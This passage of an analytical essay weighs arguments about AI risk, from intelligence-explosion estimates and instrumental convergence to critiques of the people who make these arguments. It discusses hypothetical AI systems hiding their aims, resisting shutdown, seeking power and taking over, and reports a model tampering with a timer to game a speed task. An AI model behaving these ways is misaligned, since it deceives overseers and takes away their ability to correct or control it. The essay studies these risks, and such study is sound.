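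From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

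Linear improvement in chess ratings is also more impressive than it sounds, because the Elo scale is logarithmic in odds. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. Those 60 points multiply the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by about 1.4, and 400 points multiply it by ten. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, neither description is more correct than the other.

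Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has tried to turn the dispute into a measurement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote one of its reports in 2025, ask how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. They call this number r. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month. The next doubling will need 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one did, but the machines will be working twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

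2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the pace never changes. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates, and if it is less than 1, progress slows down even though machines are doing the work.

In a later Forethought report, Davidson and Tom Houlden put r at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, very close to the tenth that Scott Alexander assumed in his example. At 3.6, each takes 39 per cent less time, while at 0.4 each takes nearly three times as long and the explosion never starts. The range is therefore consistent with both Good's prediction and Thorstad's doubts. The value of r would also fall as software approached whatever limit exists, so nobody could tell from the early acceleration how far it would go.

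Thorstad's remaining objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. In AI research, that part may be computing power. Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however good the ideas are. Forethought replies that cleverer researchers would learn more from smaller experiments. MIRI gives the same answer about laboratory science, and in both cases it is hard to know how many experiments good thinking can replace.

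### AI research in 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI added that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measurements of the agents' abilities. In OpenAI's own research, people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

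OpenAI published a follow-up in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises its estimates. In October the agents completed without human help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

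Doubling in seven months is fast, but the effect on research as a whole could be modest. If all AI research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, done one after another, and agents did 46 per cent of them instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so research would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. At 90 per cent it could go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. If research works roughly like this, automating the last few tasks would speed it up more than automating all the earlier ones, and the acceleration might look moderate until shortly before it became extreme.

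Coding agents are also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for them. The agents run on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments.

A company's progress could stay steady even if AI were contributing a lot to it. Chip makers kept up a steady pace for decades only by hiring many more researchers. AI could likewise do a large and growing share of a company's research while that research got harder at about the same rate. Progress would accelerate only if AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty.

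## What the arguments need besides intelligence

A machine could outdo people at research, strategy and persuasion without wanting to harm anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that people who fear AI overlook this. In autumn 2026, he and Scott Alexander quarrelled publicly about how much there is to fear from AI.

Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on 20 September. Six days later Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates reward put-downs more than truth, and repeated his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous. Alexander answered with an open letter in October, and Pinker replied on 23 November with a long essay in the magazine *Quillette*.

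Despite their tone, Alexander and Pinker both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, as Robbins (2026) points out in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary. But Alexander has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker thinks such figures are baseless.

### Cleverness without ambition

Pinker made his objection about motives in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He gave a fuller version in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. It defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and treats the goal itself as separate. He argues that humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominating rivals and hoarding resources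 because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competition. Engineers design AI, so it needn't share that taste. It could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves so that people can eat them.

In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski describes a former roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met and who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play the video game *World of Warcraft*. A superintelligent machine might likewise use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

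The roommate shows that someone can have ability without ambition, but a company that built an idle AI model would keep adjusting it until it did its work. Commercial AI will therefore probably be industrious, although a drive to finish jobs is very different from a drive to rule.

Most careful writers on AI risk already accept Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows almost any goal at any level of intelligence, is very nearly the same claim. MIRI lists its claims about ability separately from its predictions that superintelligent AI will pursue goals and that those goals will be the wrong ones. The distinction also applies to good motives, since a machine that hasn't inherited the human appetite for conquest hasn't inherited human sympathy either.

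Pinker is less consistent about machines that take their instructions too literally. He ridicules the idea that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, because he thinks working out what people mean is part of intelligence. But on his own account, it is possible to know what somebody wants without wanting to provide it, as a con artist does. A very intelligent machine would know that the engineers didn't want a flood, but whether it avoided one would depend on its goals.

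The stories that Pinker attacks don't always involve a lust for power, either. His November essay opens with the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander helped to write. In that ending, a superintelligent system waits until researchers think they have made it safe, and cures most diseases. In 2030 it kills everyone with biological weapons and drones because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

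Pinker also divides the path to extinction into six steps. Somebody must build a superhuman AI. The AI must adopt killing everyone as a goal or sub-goal, hide this from its engineers and escape their control, and obtain the physical means to kill eight billion people. It must then overcome everyone who resists, and carry out the plan without a fatal mistake. Pinker calculates that each step would need a probability of about 82 per cent for all six to have a 30 per cent chance of happening.

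The arithmetic is right, but dividing the probability equally is misleading, because success at the early steps makes the later ones more likely. A system far better than people at planning and deception would probably manage to hide its aims. If there were a 60 per cent chance that such a system existed, a 60 per cent chance that it had the motive, and a 95 per cent chance of each later step given the ones before, the total would still be 29 per cent. This total depends heavily on motive, and would fall to 3 per cent if the probability of motive fell from 60 to 6 per cent.

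### Whether almost any goal leads to power

The usual reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence. As *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes it, resources, survival and the removal of obstacles help with nearly any goal, so a machine would have a motive to seek them, and superintelligence would enable it to get them. The paper objects that this assumes a machine with one overriding goal, whereas a language model picks its words partly at random from plausible ways to continue a conversation.

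That objection was stronger when language models only answered questions. A model that spends a day on a programming job has to keep pursuing a goal, work around obstacles and obtain whatever access it needs. But the goal of finishing a program gives it little reason to take over the world. For that, it would need a goal that extends well beyond the job.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test how far the reply works. Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent gets its basic desires at random, and asks which choices it is then more likely to make.

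Random desires often give an agent no bias toward resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off or stop them, and each choice leads to one future that it can foresee. If its desires are random, it is as likely to prefer one future as the other, so there is a one-half chance that it resists.

Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

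The preference for later options may not be enough to support Bostrom's argument. If giving in leads to one future, while resisting lets the agent choose among 99, its favourite of the hundred will require resisting 99 per cent of the time. But people would fight back, and the outcome would then depend heavily on chance.

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. Give every future a random value between 0 and 1. If the agent gives in, it gets one future that it can foresee. If it fights, it wins with probability p, and can then choose from so many futures that the best of them is worth almost exactly 1. If it loses, it gets some other random future. Fighting is the better bet for a fraction of all possible goals equal to

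(1 + p) / 2

Fighting is the better choice for 55 per cent of possible goals when an agent has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and for 95 per cent when it has a 90 per cent chance. But if losing would leave the agent in the same position as giving in, it has nothing to lose by fighting, so fighting is better for almost every goal, even when the agent is very unlikely to win.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which also uses randomly generated goals, reaches a compatible conclusion. Power is useful for many goals, but this fact predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power. Motive is therefore less separate from ability than Pinker suggests. A machine that had no reason to fight while it was weak might acquire one as it got stronger, even if its goals stayed the same.

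*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the biases that Gallow accepts. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting anything it wants. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that plans ahead could still foresee that a new goal would make it abandon its current project, and try to prevent the change.

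The larger difficulty is that developers don't give AI systems random goals. Training might produce systems that are much safer than ones with random goals, or systems that are especially inclined to seek resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes Gallow's result to mean that predictions of harmful power-seeking need substantive assumptions about what AI agents are like and want. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and suspects that the concept is too unclear to have predicted anything.

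The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI system with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Whether a system would do so depends on how training works, so an estimate of its intelligence can't settle the question.

### Five arguments that don't need superintelligence

Superhuman intelligence is not enough to make a machine dangerous, and it may not be necessary either. One way to find out is to replace the word "intelligence" in an argument about AI risk with a list of specific abilities and see whether the conclusion still follows.

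Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* largely replaces intelligence with three more specific properties. The systems it describes have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out. Finally, they have strategic awareness, meaning they understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people.

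Carlsmith also multiplies probabilities, much as Pinker does. He originally gave these estimates, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
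| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5 per cent, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Breaking the danger into steps, as Pinker recommends, doesn't necessarily make it negligible.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on machines only about as able as people. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, then over a year, which has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the chips that trained the system could run some 300 million copies. That is nearly as many as there are people in the United States. Karnofsky thinks this many human-level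 minds could defeat humanity if they worked together against it.

Cegłowski objects to this sort of claim on the grounds that Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and a machine on a server has no arms. Karnofsky answers that the copies could make money, recruit human allies and build up equipment somewhere out of reach. If the word "intelligence" is removed from his argument, it needs only the ordinary skills of programmers, engineers, managers and negotiators, multiplied by hundreds of millions. The conclusion still follows, provided that the copies share an aim and nobody switches off their data centres in time. But the copies would also share weaknesses, so if the system can't do accounts, none of its 300 million copies could do them.

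Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a quieter disaster in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Training a system to improve a measurement is easier than training it to improve what people wanted to measure. A system rewarded for lowering a police force's crime figures might learn to prevent crimes, or to discourage victims from reporting them. If companies and governments keep handing over decisions to such systems, the figures will keep improving while what they are meant to measure gets worse. Eventually people may no longer understand enough to fix the problem.

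The machines in this scenario need only the ability to find out what scores well and enough influence over the score. They don't need to plan a revolt. AI systems already have some of this ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the timer when its task was to make a program run faster.

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. In November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is still worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. But AI systems would need more abilities to take over than to produce a false crime figure. They would have to plan over long periods, hide what they were doing and probably cooperate with one another.

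In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that depends almost not at all on AI misbehaving. They argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. Rulers who can live on oil money often need their citizens less and treat them worse. If AI did most of the work, governments could likewise live on AI revenue, and people would lose much of their bargaining power. The firms that profited could also use their money to influence laws and culture, which would make the loss harder to reverse.

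This is close to Patel's picture of automated firms outcompeting everyone else, and it doesn't require genius-level AI, only machines that can do most jobs acceptably for less money than people charge. The political part of the argument is doubtful, because rulers who don't need their citizens' labour won't necessarily neglect them. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that AI would weaken democratic institutions more than oil did in Norway.

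The remaining argument is that people will use AI to seize power. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, finds this more worrying than extinction. In 2015, Pinker considered a version in which a malevolent human releases an army of robots. He thought it unlikely, partly because the villain would need accomplices who were all competent, loyal and able to keep a secret.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought point out that anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it. AI could remove that safeguard, because a leader whose machines could do their work would not need their consent. Developers could also build secret loyalties into systems that other people relied on. In this argument, "intelligence" means the ability to fight, watch people, break into computers and run an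 administration. The conclusion follows if one ambitious person has access to AI with those abilities.

This table compares the five arguments with the five premises of the standard argument.

| Argument | 1. General intelligence is real | 2. Machines can have far more of it | 3. It brings power | 4. The gap opens fast | 5. Machines' aims conflict with ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: power-seeking | Not needed | Only for some powerful abilities | Only for those abilities | Not needed | Needed |
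| Karnofsky: many copies | Needed, as human-like breadth | Not needed | Partly, with numbers adding the rest | Partly, because copies arrive quickly | Needed, and copies must cooperate |
| Christiano: measurements | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, because people hand over decisions | Not needed | Needed, but only as a wrong target |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual loss | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, because people lose bargaining power | Not needed | Not needed |
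| Misuse: seizure of power | Not needed | Only for some abilities | Only for those abilities | Not needed, but a lead over rivals helps | Not needed, because the machine obeys |

The entries for Christiano describe his 2019 account of measurements rather than the takeover he warned about in 2026.

Proof that general intelligence doesn't exist would damage Karnofsky's argument but leave the others mostly intact. Karnofsky could repair his argument by replacing the identical copies with a large mixed team of specialised systems, but he would then find it harder to explain why they all had the same aim.

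No premise appears in every row, and no single remedy would deal with all five dangers. Perfectly obedient machines would remove the threat that Carlsmith and Karnofsky describe, but they are what somebody planning a coup would want. Slower progress would give people more time to notice a hostile army of copies, but it would do less about gradual disempowerment, which might take decades anyway.

Pinker's calculation also leaves out this variety. He multiplies the steps along one route to extinction, but there may be several routes to disaster. Five independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, would give about a 23 per cent chance of at least one disaster. The chance could be as low as 5 per cent if the five always happened together. The routes here overlap, since all of them depend on very capable AI. Not all of them end in extinction, and gradual disempowerment or a dictatorship might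 leave nearly everyone alive.

### What a list of abilities leaves out

Replacing "intelligence" with a list of specific abilities makes the arguments easier to check but the most extreme conclusions harder to reach. MIRI's leaders are more than 90 per cent confident of extinction because they expect a superintelligence to get past whatever people do to stop it, including defences that nobody has invented yet. A machine skilled at engineering, hacking and persuasion would be dangerous, but having those skills doesn't mean it would get past every defence. Someone who gives up the general concept can still be very worried about AI, but has much less reason to be nearly certain of extinction.

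The greater loss is the ability to predict what machines will do in untested situations. Alexander gives a good example in his letter to Pinker. The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got simple questions wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to the two already there. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. The following year Pinker observed that chatbots could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially.

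Alexander correctly predicted that later models would answer questions that earlier ones could not, because he expected later models to be more intelligent in general. A list of what GPT-3 could do would have given him no reason to predict this.

The general concept of intelligence is less useful for predicting how well a system will perform, as the tax tests showed. For a job that exists today, testing the system is much more reliable than reasoning from its intelligence.

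A conflict with a machine might involve tasks that don't exist today. A spectator who knows that Magnus Carlsen is the stronger player can bet on him in a position neither player has ever seen, even without being able to predict a single move. A list of the openings Carlsen has memorised would not justify that bet. Governments that test AI systems for skill at hacking, virology and persuasion have only such a list. They can prepare for the dangers they have thought of, but a capable opponent would have good reason to try something else.

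## What critics say about the people who make these arguments

Some critics focus less on the premises of the argument about AI risk than on the people who believe them. They make five claims about these people, often all at once: that they overrate cleverness because they are clever themselves; that they took the idea from science fiction and treat it like a religion; that their concept of intelligence has long been used to rank human beings; that their warnings benefit the companies that build AI; and that their field recruits and funds people who already share its members' views.

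Each claim needs its own evidence, and even if all five were true, the people they describe could still be right about AI. The claims also apply to different people. A complaint about the writers who gathered around MIRI in the 2000s may not apply to Alan Turing, or to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades developing neural networks before warning about them.

### Clever people and cleverness

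Maciej Cegłowski subtitled his 2016 talk on Idle Words "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He finds many believers in superintelligence "freakishly smart" and able to out-argue almost anyone, and he suspects that very clever people are unusually easy to convert to this worry. He admits that he is easily persuaded himself. When he lived in rural Vermont, he sometimes pulled over while driving home at night because a radio programme about conspiracies had convinced him that a UFO was about to abduct him.

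Cegłowski recommends judging a strange idea from both the inside and the outside. Suppose some people in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You can take the inside view by asking how they know and weighing their answers. You can also take the outside view and notice that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Everything about them except their argument suggests a cult, even if their case may seem unanswerable after an hour. Cegłowski took part of this advice from an essay by Scott Alexander, who had noticed that he found one crackpot history after another convincing even though they contradicted each other.

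Cegłowski's "outside argument" is about what believing in superintelligence does to people. He thinks it makes them grandiose, because no ordinary problem seems as important as the fate of trillions of future beings, and gives them an excuse to seek power so that they can fix the world before a machine takes it over. Bostrom's book lists six things a machine would have to master to take over the world: making itself more intelligent, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Cegłowski says Silicon Valley's believers were working through the same list, which he calls "AI cosplay". His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

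This is one programmer's impression of his own industry, and prominent people's own writing is better evidence that they overrate intelligence. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) quotes a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". About 8,000 people signed an open letter that repeated the claim. Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that people in the eighteenth century would have put hard work and thrift first. Even Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who tried to prove that genius runs in families, thought achievement also took zeal and hard work.

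Cave is right about that sentence, since civilisation also depends on people cooperating and on each generation preserving what the last one learned. But an exaggeration in a newspaper doesn't show that its authors exaggerated because they are clever. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same kind of work. Hinton and Bengio think AI might kill everyone and LeCun thinks this is nonsense, so something other than brilliance must explain their disagreement.

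Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the phrase "computational bigots" for people who put their faith in intelligence. Alexander says that for years the standard way to promote a new approach to AI was to accuse rivals of believing in a mystical substance called intelligence, then claim that what really mattered was emotion, having a body, or curiosity. Some added that the believers only wanted to show how intelligent they were. Alexander again answers with the bitter lesson, since OpenAI's large general-purpose networks worked.

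This is a good answer to anyone who thought the concept of intelligence was useless for building AI, but a weaker one to Cegłowski, who also complains that believers expect intelligence to overcome everything else. He mentions the Emu War of the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the emus that were damaging farms, and the birds scattered and mostly escaped. The example isn't very persuasive, because humans still control how the land is used, and farmers later did much better against the emus with fences and a government bounty.

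MIRI had a different complaint about Brooks. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praises him for dispelling myths about what AI could do at the time but says he hardly engages with Bostrom's ideas. MIRI, too, explains its opponents' views by the kind of people they are, suggesting that people who spend their days testing image-recognition software find it easy to see anyone worried about AI as a naive technophobe.

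Cegłowski's own opening story illustrates a further problem with the outside view. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounded at least as absurd as a claim about UFOs, and they did the calculation to check it. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds that well. That is equal reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident reassurance.

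In 2016 a sceptic could point out that the people most worried about superintelligence were bloggers and philosophers with odd ideas about living for ever. Two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks have since become worried too. Anyone who took the outside view in 2016, judging the idea by the people who held it, should now find it more respectable, although the argument itself has hardly changed.

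### Science fiction and religion

In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that machines would soon pass human intelligence and bring about a "Singularity", after which life would be unrecognisable. Farrell and Shalizi admire the novels but think it is a scandal that the idea of the Singularity still shapes debate. They say many of the people who founded and funded modern AI companies believed this myth and planned their businesses around it.

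Vinge influenced the early writers. Yudkowsky has said that he found his purpose in life as a teenager, while reading one of Vinge's books. But Vinge was also a professor of mathematics and computer science. His 1993 essay quotes I. J. Good on the ultraintelligent machine, and he took the central idea from Good's scientific paper, published nearly thirty years earlier.

The worry is older still, so it cannot have originated in the fiction of the 1990s. Turing had expressed it by 1951. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a coming "singularity" with his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, who described the conversation in 1958. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, that the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines grew more capable.

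The people who make these arguments could have got the idea from earlier fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots exterminate humanity. Scientists have also influenced fiction, as when I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Scientists and novelists have borrowed from each other for a century, and it is hard to say which group borrowed first.

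Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* answers the charge that AI risk is science fiction by pointing to serious people who believed in the risk. One example is that when Google bought DeepMind for $400 million, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board. But this example also supports Farrell and Shalizi's claim that believers were founding the companies.

Farrell and Shalizi object more to what the myth hides than to its age. They think a language model is a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy, and that it is a mistake to see it as an agent in the making. Such technologies condense an enormous amount of information about people into something that others can use. A language model does this with the writing of millions of people, much as a price does with the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers. A person who consults a model is therefore dealing indirectly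 with all those writers, although it feels like talking to a machine.

This is a useful way to think about a chatbot that answers questions, but it is less helpful for a system that a company has trained to work towards a goal for a day without supervision. It is also less reassuring than it might sound. Farrell and Shalizi point out that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, yet have often been indifferent or hostile to particular people and have displaced older ways of life. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar fear without relying on science fiction.

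Cegłowski makes the comparison with religion in most detail. In his account, believers think a superintelligence would know everything, be able to do anything, and be either benevolent or a devil, and they say people must act now and give money. He counts four ways in which believers hope to live for ever: medical nanotechnology, copying their brains into computers, resurrection from other people's memories, and restoration from a backup if the universe turns out to be a simulation. He adds that anyone who accepts the danger has to accept a whole set of such beliefs.

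The arguments about AI risk don't require the other beliefs in the basket, however. None of the arguments by Carlsmith, Karnofsky or Christiano depends on nanotechnology or life in a simulation. Ozy Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that plenty of people worry about advanced AI without hoping to transcend the human body. The comparison with religion also fits the hopes better than the fears. In apocalyptic religions, the faithful usually expect to be saved, but MIRI's leaders expect to die with everyone else if somebody builds superintelligence.

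In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book of essays about the singularity, Stephen Cave describes the idea as a blank surface onto which people project ancient fantasies of heaven, hell and immortality. He once thought these religious overtones were a good reason to doubt the idea, but he came to take it more seriously because fantasizing about something doesn't mean it won't happen. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they could do it.

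### A history of ranking people

In a 2020 paper, Cave examines what people have used the concept of intelligence for. In ancient Greece, Plato proposed that philosophers should rule. Aristotle used differences in reasoning ability to defend the existing order, in which men ruled women and masters ruled slaves. For most of the next two thousand years, Christian Europe cared more about piety and royal descent than about intelligence. The idea that superior minds should rule became popular again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to kings and European empires wanted a justification for taking other people's land.

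One of Cave's examples is the people of Tasmania. Some Victorian writers excused their destruction on the grounds that they had added nothing to human knowledge, and took their simple technology as proof of inferior minds. Joseph Henrich attributes the simple technology to rising seas, which left too few people to learn from one another. His explanation doesn't depend on any difference in minds, and even his critics don't assume one.

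In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed an intelligence test to find children who needed extra help at school. Psychologists in the American eugenics movement, which wanted to control who had children, then adapted it to rank everyone. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of these psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to argue that some races were innately more intelligent than others, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of race was baseless. Brigham also created the SAT, the university entrance test whose two halves Alexander uses to show that abilities are correlated.

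Cave takes no position on whether general intelligence exists, and says that misuse of the concept does not discredit the whole science of mental testing. The two halves of the SAT still correlate, regardless of what Brigham believed. Cave argues that people who have long associated intelligence with dominance will expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them. In a talk reported by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), he traced fears of doomsday partly to this way of understanding intelligence.

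That may well explain why the comparison with gorillas feels so natural. But the colonial argument was that superior minds have a right to rule. People who warn about AI risk argue that superior machines might be able to rule, and they regard that outcome as a disaster. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from good aims, contradicts Aristotle's view that the weaker mind is better off under the stronger one.

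A few people in the industry do believe that greater intelligence gives a right to rule. The writer Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among Silicon Valley's AI researchers as a kind of anthropologist, describes one such man in an interview that Qureshi introduces on the Effective Altruism Forum. The man thought superintelligent AI would deserve the future more than humans do, and worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", might still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the AI companies. Cave's history applies much better to that man than to someone who wants humans to stay in charge.

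The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more specific charge. They say that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, comes from a bundle of seven related movements. They call it TESCREAL, after the initials:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- Extropianism looks forward to settling space and creating minds very different from human ones.
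- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence.
- Cosmism has much the same hopes as extropianism.
- Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky, which tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says the values behind the pursuit of AGI go back to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. It adds that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes are still widespread among the people pursuing AGI, and that they use the language of safety to avoid accountability for the harm their systems do. The link to eugenics is easiest to see in transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and became president of Britain's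 Eugenics Society two years later.

Brennan replies that the TESCREAL label combines people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan accepts that they share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future, just as Republicans and Democrats agree on much about voting and free speech. But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as though they held them all.

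Brennan makes a good case against the bundle but doesn't deal with the history of eugenics, which is central to Gebru and Torres's paper and needs its own answer. Huxley's career shows that some transhumanist ideas came from a eugenicist, but not that a programmer who has never heard of Huxley holds his views. Globaia, which presents the paper's main points for a general audience, adds the caveat that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. Galton invented both the word "eugenics" and the statistical idea of correlation, and psychologists who reject everything he believed about heredity and race still calculate correlations.

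Present attitudes would be better evidence than ancestry. If people in the field rank human beings by intelligence and care less about those at the bottom, this should show in how they hire and what they build. Torres quotes thought experiments in which philosophers weigh the lives of people alive today against vast numbers of future people. Brennan answers that moral philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, and that Torres has found little sign of anyone acting on these.

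Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out most of what parents do. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested testing whether it could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A trading program that can't do physical tasks might pass Suleyman's test but fail Wozniak's.

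Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because intelligence, like health, is a concept that both describes and evaluates, and people with different values will reasonably define it differently. They object that AI companies present the choice of definition as a technical matter and make it for everyone else. Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of researchers later argued in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the field should give up AGI as its goal, partly because it leaves so little room to ask who decides what AI is for.

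One choice they discuss, how to define intelligence, directly affects the argument about risk. Most definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching a goal, whatever it is, but a definition could also include the ability to judge which goals are worth having. On that definition, a machine that turned the world into paperclips would not count as very intelligent. It would be just as dangerous, though, so changing the definition would help only if developers built machines with good judgement.

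For people worried about catastrophe, the list of relevant abilities depends on values only in a modest sense. These people include hacking and persuasion because those abilities would help a machine seize control. Someone who valued caring for children more than either could still agree with the list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also note that Bostrom, unlike most writers on AGI, doesn't require a superintelligence to be general.

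Anyone who talks about machines becoming "more intelligent", including Turing, Wiener, Hinton and Bengio, uses a concept with this history. The charge about TESCREAL applies to far fewer people. Turing died before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism", and Wiener died long before the rationalist and effective altruist communities existed.

### Who profits from the warnings

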